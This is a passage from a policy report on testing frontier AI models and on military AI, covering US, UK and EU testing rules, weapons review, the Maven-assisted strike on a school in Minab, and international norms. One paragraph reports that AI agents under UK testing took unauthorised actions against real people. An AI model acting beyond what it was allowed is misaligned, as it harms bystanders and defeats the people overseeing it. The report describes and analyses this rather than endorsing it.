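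Critics of the new arrangement fear that politicians will alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its mandate still includes unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks, which the NSA's benchmark doesn't cover. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of risks in chemistry, in October through a partnership with the centre.

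### Britain and the European Union

Britain's testing institute, AISI, has no legal power to demand a model or block a release either. It relies on developers' goodwill, but the access they give can be extensive. In July 2026 its testers ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important hacking safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. These were the tests in which AI agents acted against real people. AISI disclosed 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. The British and American governments have been in dispute over the institute's early access to American models.

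The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the developer responsible for testing. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which includes help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold.

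Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model, test it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | NSA and other agencies; CAISSI for unclassified tests | AISI | The developer; the Commission can also test |
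| Must the developer take part? | No | No | Yes, above the threshold |
| Threshold | Classified | None in law | Published: 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Open-weight models | Apparently outside the August framework | AISI can test them | Covered above the threshold |
| Power over a release | None under the order; export controls as a separate tool | None | Restriction, withdrawal, recall and fines |

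A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model in Europe, and the Commission's own tests will usually come afterwards. The prospect of a fine should still make developers test more carefully before release. A recall of an open-weight model could stop new downloads from the developer's site, but people would keep the copies they already had.

The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states. If a French company sells a general-purpose model to the public and the French army also uses it, the company still has to test the model. If the company turns it into a targeting system for the army alone, the Act does not apply to that system. European rules can make it harder for a terrorist to get help from a public model, but they have almost no effect on what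 European armies field.

### Voluntary or mandatory

Voluntary testing is quick to set up, and officials can change the tests as models change without new legislation. RAND, in a study of developers' security practices, warns that overly strict government requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Overly strict testing requirements probably carry the same risks. A month's delay, for example, would hurt a start-up with one product more than it would hurt Google.

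RAND also questions whether self-regulation is adequate, since competition gives companies a reason to cut corners. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Such an accord depends on the good intentions of the companies it is supposed to check, although the signatories accepted that its steps might later become law.

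The government's own testing scheme is less voluntary than it looks, because BIS has warned developers against bypassing it. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected voluntary review to become hard for companies to refuse, and Adam Thierer of R Street already calls it a "de facto licensing regime". If officials can hold back a model anyway, a statute could at least give the developer a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. These protections seem a better argument for mandatory testing than the fear that companies will stay away, since most of the leading ones have agreed to take part.

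Members of Congress have proposed several bills on AI governance. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan argues that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

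### Secret or published criteria

There are good reasons to keep test problems secret: a developer could train its model on published problems and get a misleading score, and foreign hackers would learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult. These reasons apply less to the threshold and the kinds of task, which could be published without revealing the problems. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and that the public has no chance to comment on the standard. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute adds that outsiders can't judge whether the benchmarks are any good.

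The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors because they have secure facilities and technical staff and don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Another assessor would use part of a 30-day window, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already work under Pentagon contracts. Those contracts also limit the centres' independence from the Pentagon.

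The NSA has a conflict of interest as well, because it hacks foreign computers. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the same models it judges for dangerous hacking ability. Few civilian bodies could judge that ability as well as the NSA, which is a strong reason to involve it, but it is a poor choice as the only judge if the aim includes preventing misuse by America's own forces.

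### Developers who never submit a model

American pre-release testing does not cover a Chinese developer that does not submit its models. Ropes & Gray expects that even developers in other countries may hesitate to give a model to an American signals intelligence agency, because of domestic concerns about data sovereignty and national security.

If a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, officials can download and test the model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Such a test can show defenders what to prepare for, but it comes too late to delay anyone's access. If the developer supplies only its own country's army, outsiders may not know that the model exists.

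The EU can do slightly more, because its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission could fine Z.ai for ignoring the rules, though it might struggle to collect if the company has little property in Europe.

Testing American models before release may slightly delay foreign models that are trained on their answers, a practice called distillation. A Chinese laboratory can't train on the answers of a model it can't yet use, so delaying general release by a month might postpone a copy by up to a month.

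The delay also leaves defenders less time to repair their systems. Suppose a Chinese equivalent appears 240 days after an American model is finished. If the government takes its full 30 days before trusted partners get access, those partners lose an eighth of the time they could have spent on repairs. Giving some partners access during the review would avoid much of this loss.

The Chinese government is best placed to make Z.ai test a model before publishing it. Chinese regulators already require companies to register many public chatbots before launch, but their checks focus largely on content such as political speech. China's October draft on exports of hacking technology suggests that its government shares some of the US government's concern about armed groups. Requiring developers there to test open-weight models for hacking abilities before publication could delay those groups, though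 probably not China's own army.

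## Testing and legal review of AI that armed forces use

Governments use export controls and pre-release tests mainly to keep capable AI away from others. They can also slow misuse by their own armed forces if they hold back a system until lawyers and testers have examined it. Armies want the dangerous abilities that testers of public models look for, so military tests need to measure how often those abilities fail. A government has much more power over its own army than over a foreign one, because it buys the system, sets the tests and commands the users. However, the examiners usually work for the organisation that wants the weapon, which weakens this safeguard.

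### Legal review of new weapons

Most countries must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". China and Russia are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026).

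Government lawyers reviewing a weapon check whether a treaty bans it outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. If the weapon is a drone that picks its own targets, whether soldiers can aim it depends on how often the software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier, so the lawyers need test results to finish their review. They can approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only in areas without civilian traffic.

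Article 36 is a fairly weak check on misuse. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and no outside body can overrule it. The lawyers consider how the armed forces expect to use the weapon, so their approval doesn't make any particular attack lawful. Software that only recommends targets may go unreviewed if a state doesn't regard it as a weapon or a method of warfare.

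### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense sets out its rules on autonomy in Directive 3000.09, whose current public text is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

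Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before units receive it. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review if the military need is urgent. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. Developers must show that a system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If machine learning later changes how a system operates, the system must go through testing again.

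President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order was part of National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American and allied troops. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment.

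The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive. A revision could improve it. In July, Just Security published an argument that the directive needs tighter definitions because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Congress may also write some rules, since a Senate committee has approved provisions on the subject, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

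### Testing a target-recognition system

An army testing software that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video needs pictures of launchers and of things that resemble them, such as fuel tankers, buses and farm machinery. The pictures should come from places that the developer did not use in training. Otherwise the software may score well by recognizing a kind of fence that often stands near launchers in the training pictures, rather than the launchers themselves.

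The testers then vary the conditions, using pictures taken at dusk, through dust or with a cheap camera, and pictures of launchers under camouflage netting. They should report the results for each condition separately. If nine tenths of the pictures show midday scenes and the rest show dusk, software that is right 99 percent of the time at midday and 60 percent at dusk will average about 95 percent, and an army that knows only the average may use it at dusk.

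Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose the drones film 10,000 objects, of which 1 percent are launchers. Software that finds 95 percent of the launchers will correctly flag 95 of the 100. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 objects, it will also produce 198 false alarms. Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or about 32 percent, are then real. In general:

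share of alarms that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of objects that are targets, s is the share of targets that the software finds, and f is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. With s at 95 percent and f at 2 percent, the result depends heavily on p:

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
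| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 200 | 5% |

Developers often test the software on about as many targets as other objects, because they want it to learn to recognize launchers. In a city, where nearly everything is civilian, a much larger share of alarms will be false. An army that relies on a 98 percent score from such a test will greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm there indicates a real target.

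For nine in ten alarms to be real when 1 percent of objects are targets, the software must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 940 of the other objects, instead of 1 in 50. If testers see no false alarms in n independent pictures of harmless objects, they can be 95 percent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. To show that the software meets the 1 in 940 limit, they would need about 2,800 such pictures with no false alarms, and another 2,800 for each additional condition they want to approve.

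A human check can remove many false alarms, so testers have to measure the operators' performance as well. If, to use invented rates, operators with enough time accept 95 percent of the real alarms and reject 90 percent of the false ones, they would approve about 90 launchers and 20 other objects from the 293 alarms, and 18 percent of the approved targets would be wrong. If hurried operators reject only half the false alarms, they would approve 99 other objects along with the 90 launchers, and most of the approved targets would be wrong. An army can measure its operators' actual rates by giving them a realistic workload that includes known false alarms.

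Updates make testing and legal review harder. Armies have good reason to retrain software on recent pictures from the front, but Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. Small changes in the training data can also shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand, so testers can't assume that an update affects only what its developer meant to change.

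Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that they can review systems during development and find problems while they are easy to fix. This seems a good way to save time. However, the companies would decide when to consult the advisers, so somebody independent should still run the final test. An army could also keep a large set of secret pictures and automatically test every update on them before release, which would catch many regressions within hours.

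### Maven and the strike on Minab

Maven is the Pentagon's best-known AI project. It began in 2017 and identifies objects in images and video, which helps commands locate them and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Palantir supplies the current version. That version helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

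On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

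Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, because the officials described several causes and the Pentagon has not published the review.

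Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision. These statements are consistent with Bloomberg's account, since a person can approve a bad recommendation and software can work as designed on bad data.

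In March the Pentagon opened an independent investigation into the Iran school strike and interviewed service members who took part, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

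### What testing could have caught

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the first failure was in the intelligence. Software that reads an old picture correctly will pass an accuracy test and still recommend a building whose use has since changed. A legal weapons review would not have helped either, because a Tomahawk is a lawful weapon and hits the coordinates its operators enter.

Testers could still have looked for the problem by examining the whole process instead of the software alone. They could plant former military sites now in civilian use in a practice database and count how many reach the final target list. They could also check whether the system warns operators when its latest image of a site is years old. Such a warning is easy to build. A rule that nobody may strike a site without a recent image would probably have done more to protect Minab than a better recognition model.

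Testing could also have revealed excessive reliance on AI if the trial's operators had worked at wartime speed. The problem is not new. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer thought Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

Other failures were failures of command. Newsweek reports that warnings were ignored, and Erfan describes deep cuts to an office for protecting civilians. Testing software can't make a commander heed a warning or keep enough analysts. Having enough analysts need not have slowed the campaign much. If a careful check of one target takes two hours, checking 1,000 takes 250 eight-hour shifts, which is modest for an operation of that size. Analysts can also check many fixed sites before a war begins.

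Directive 3000.09 probably left a gap here too. People had approved the missiles' targets, so the strike likely involved no autonomous weapon that required senior review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring systems like Maven under the directive, although officials would need a definition that doesn't cover every database intelligence analysts use.

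### Cuts to the Pentagon's testers

The Pentagon has been reducing its capacity for independent testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of major weapons and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

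The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 to 173, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), but the number per civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced oversight. Staff told the auditors that they were now assigned programmes outside their expertise, and that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also worried that the armed services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. As of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route. This limited oversight matters for AI because software developers are likely to prefer the fast track.

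By the end of July the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Some test results have to stay secret, but these reports were already public, so removing them mostly makes it harder for Congress and outside researchers to notice a faulty system.

The Pentagon's separate office for responsible AI is also short of staff. In February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks to make its AI trustworthy. By April 2026 it had completed 35 of them, or 55 percent, against a target of 76 percent for fiscal year 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets*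 (2026). The Pentagon also had no measure of whether the completed tasks had made any system more reliable.

The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities and that the Pentagon has accepted GAO's two recommendations, on staffing and on the council's role. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, or about 126 for each of the three people in post. The armed services, which want to use the systems, also do much of the checking themselves.

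### Suppliers' terms of use

A company that sells AI to an armed force can write limits into the contract. Anthropic's terms for national security customers banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

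In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The order relies on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude suppliers on national security grounds.

The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Eastman (2026) supports this view in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. A company that can change or withdraw a model during a war has real power over the people relying on it.

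According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling against it gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also says the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

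Courts have so far disagreed. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

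The government's strongest point is about control of the software, and it applies to any company that updates a model after selling it. The Pentagon could deal with much of that risk by keeping its own copy of the model and testing each update, without punishing a company for its terms. Few people would dispute that it could also buy from another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable, but the declaration that the supplier is a security risk is disputed.

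NSPM-11 has since changed what suppliers can ask for. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and agencies are to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policy. Agencies must also test the systems for security and reliability, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes, and may not use AI for unlawful surveillance. The memorandum therefore shifts responsibility for the checks from the seller to the government, which relies on testing staff that the Pentagon has been cutting.

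Suppliers' terms of use are a limited check on military use of AI. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would probably not have stopped the Minab strike, since a person apparently approved it. A supplier may also be unable to see how an army uses its model on a classified network. If a competitor sells an equally good model for any lawful use, one company's refusal delays the armed forces only until they switch.

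## Allied norms on military AI and how they bind

A supplier's terms of use depend on a single company and a weapons-testing rule on a single defence ministry, but allies who agree on a norm give each other a reason to keep to it after the supplier or minister changes. Nearly all existing norms on military AI are non-binding, so no court can enforce them, and there is little public evidence so far that they have changed what any army does.

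### How a norm can work without a court

CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) draws on the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink to divide the life of a norm into three stages. First a few governments promote it, then others join once enough important states have accepted it, and eventually officials follow it as a matter of course. Norms spread more easily if key states find them acceptable, outsiders can check who complies, and someone can enforce them.

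If ten allies agreed not to use target-recognition software in untested conditions, an army among them that used daylight-tested software at dusk would violate the agreement even if nobody died, whereas previously it would only arguably have been careless. If norms settle what counts as a breach, allied governments and investigators should judge incidents by the agreed standard instead of arguing each time about how much care the law requires.

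States can also write the agreement into their doctrine and procurement contracts. A ministry can then refuse to pay a company that has no test results for use at dusk, even if nobody in the unit has heard of the agreement. Manuals and contracts that changed after a state joined would be evidence of this effect, and a product that a ministry rejected would be stronger evidence. The Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons can't be an effect of the US declaration on military AI, because the Pentagon issued it about three weeks before the declaration's launch in February 2023.

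Allies can punish violations by withholding the intelligence, bases and equipment they share. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were unlawful. Washington disputed the report, and the strikes had nothing to do with AI, but a similar response to a military use of AI would be evidence that allied norms bind. There seems to be no public case of an ally cutting cooperation over an AI system.

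Finally, a norm gives officials grounds to refuse. A colonel who thinks the software isn't ready can cite a text the minister signed, which is safer than offering a personal opinion. Audits, testimony or leaked emails might reveal such refusals. Armies rarely publicise them, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

A long list of signatures doesn't show any of these effects. CIGI describes "norm signalling", in which a state endorses a norm for its reputation or for a seat in the discussion without changing what it does.

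### The American declaration, NATO and the REAIM summits

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the main American text. It contains ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training, testing and methods that auditors can follow. In November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. By the following March, 54 had, and the State Department hosted a meeting where the endorsing states planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

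CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) considered the declaration's broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it, but warned that the declaration "could easily die on the vine" without significant American effort. The joint work does appear to have stopped after the change of administration in January 2025.

NATO's members adopted six principles in their October 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO is in principle well placed to give a norm practical effect, since it buys equipment and sets standards that members must meet to operate together. In 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven, about six months after setting out what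 it needed. NATO doesn't appear to have published any account of how it tested the system against its principles, so outsiders can't tell whether the principles affected the purchase.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies and researchers. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the text of the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the text of the second, held in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's foreign ministry, now lists 45 signatories, which do not include the United States or China.

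Twenty-four of NATO's 32 members are on the Spanish list. The other eight include the United States, as well as Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" between responsible restrictions and the fear of limiting themselves while adversaries do not, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* adds that governments unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign statements it might oppose.

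The Netherlands and South Korea have also sponsored two resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly, in 2024 and 2025. The second called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes the resolutions as a way to bring the summits' ideas to more states, rather than as a competing process.

### What the texts say

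The texts overlap a good deal. The table also includes the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add a protocol for each type of weapon.

| Text | Human control | Testing | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Trained personnel who can make informed judgments | Rigorous testing for well-defined uses, throughout the system's life | Use within a responsible human chain of command |
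| NATO principles, 2021 | Ability to disengage or switch off a system | Testing and assurance within stated use cases | Clear human responsibility |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | AI supports human judgement and does not replace it; the degree of involvement depends on context | Testing built into doctrine and procurement, with certification where appropriate | Audit trails, incident reports and clear chains of command |
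| Convention draft, December 2025 | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Testing that includes realistic simulations | States must investigate and report possible violations |

The wording on human control varies most. The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control", because a commander can use judgement when choosing and launching a weapon without controlling what it does afterwards. The Convention draft combines the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", then lists measures that an outsider could at least partly check. For example, an investigator can establish that a drone flew 40 kilometres outside its permitted area, but would struggle to show that its operator used too little judgement.

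Of the four texts, the REAIM text from A Coruña has the testing provisions closest to something a procurement office could use. It ties each system to the uses it has been tested for, so any other use is a visible departure. None of the four sets a maximum error rate, though, so a state could test a poor system thoroughly and field it anyway.

All of these norms leave responsibility with people. That helps counter the excuse that the software made the decision, but it doesn't identify who in a long chain should answer for a bad target. After the strike on the school in Minab, for example, responsibility could lie with whoever failed to update the intelligence, whoever approved the target or whoever cut the staff who might have checked it. The audit trails and after-action reviews in the A Coruña text would help determine who was responsible, if the government published the results.

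### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has apparently made no such commitment.

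The agreement with China is narrower than the allied statement. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. In 1983 the danger came from a false warning. The Biden-Xi wording would allow an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles, as long as a person gave the order to fire back. The allied wording covers warning systems too, although outsiders cannot inspect command centres to check compliance.

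Nuclear powers have been unwilling to let others write the norm of human control over nuclear weapons. The United States removed a nuclear clause from the first version of the Political Declaration before other states endorsed the text. RSIS reports that the A Coruña text left out an international commission's recommendation for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. The norm still has a fair chance of holding, because leaders have strong reasons of their own not to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

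### The autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva

In early September 2026 the UN expert group agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording could cover sensors and software that only sometimes feed an autonomous weapon. The group's chair said the meaning had not changed.

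If Sari is right, states might have to carry out legal reviews of data-processing systems that they don't regard as weapons. That could make it harder for software like Maven to escape review. Such software could still escape, because the definition depends on a weapon that can strike without an operator's intervention, and people approved the targets in Iran.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the draft for that session a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Earlier drafts had contained a version of the second rule. To illustrate the need for that rule, the ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries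 soldiers temporarily, which an autonomous weapon might attack after it has returned to civilian use.

The second rule would make some breaches much easier to identify. It would have forbidden an autonomous attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if the station supplied troops, because a petrol station is not military by nature. Under existing law, a lawyer has to find out who was buying the fuel before judging whether the attack was lawful.

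A large majority of states wanted to turn the elements into a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained. But the Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

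The review conference in November therefore produced a compromise. The expert group may "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that people could view the outcome positively or negatively.

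Over the next two years, the September elements may matter more than the unfinished treaty. States that disagree on most other issues have accepted a common definition, and a ministry can add it to its manuals and contracts without waiting for 2028.

### The American position

The US government says it prefers voluntary norms, and at the review conference it favoured them over treaty prohibitions. Along with Russia, it argues that existing law is sufficient, as ThePrint also reports. But it didn't endorse the A Coruña text, which is voluntary. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* had predicted that the United States would not actively drive the discussions as it had at earlier summits.

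US domestic policy on accountability for military AI has changed less than US diplomacy suggests. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 places responsibility for AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. According to Fudan University, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees considerable continuity with the Biden administration on this point. Shortly before the memorandum, the Pentagon made agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

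The Pentagon's overdue revision of its directive on autonomous weapons will show how much of the older norm survives. If the new text keeps the requirements for realistic testing and human judgment, the norm will still be in force after the diplomacy that promoted it has ended. If it drops them, allies could object, but they would be relying on a declaration that the United States sponsored and has since neglected.

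### Blinding lasers and submarines

In October 1995, states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. At the time, a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes from kilometres away, and the Pentagon was developing its own. The ban is now a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and more than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, China and Russia. There seems to be no confirmed case since then of an army using such weapons on a large scale.

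Armies gave up little by complying with the ban on blinding lasers. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle sensors, and soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy. The forbidden weapon was also easy to define by its purpose, and governments acted before any army had come to depend on it. Horror at permanent blindness helped too, perhaps especially among soldiers who could imagine being blinded themselves.

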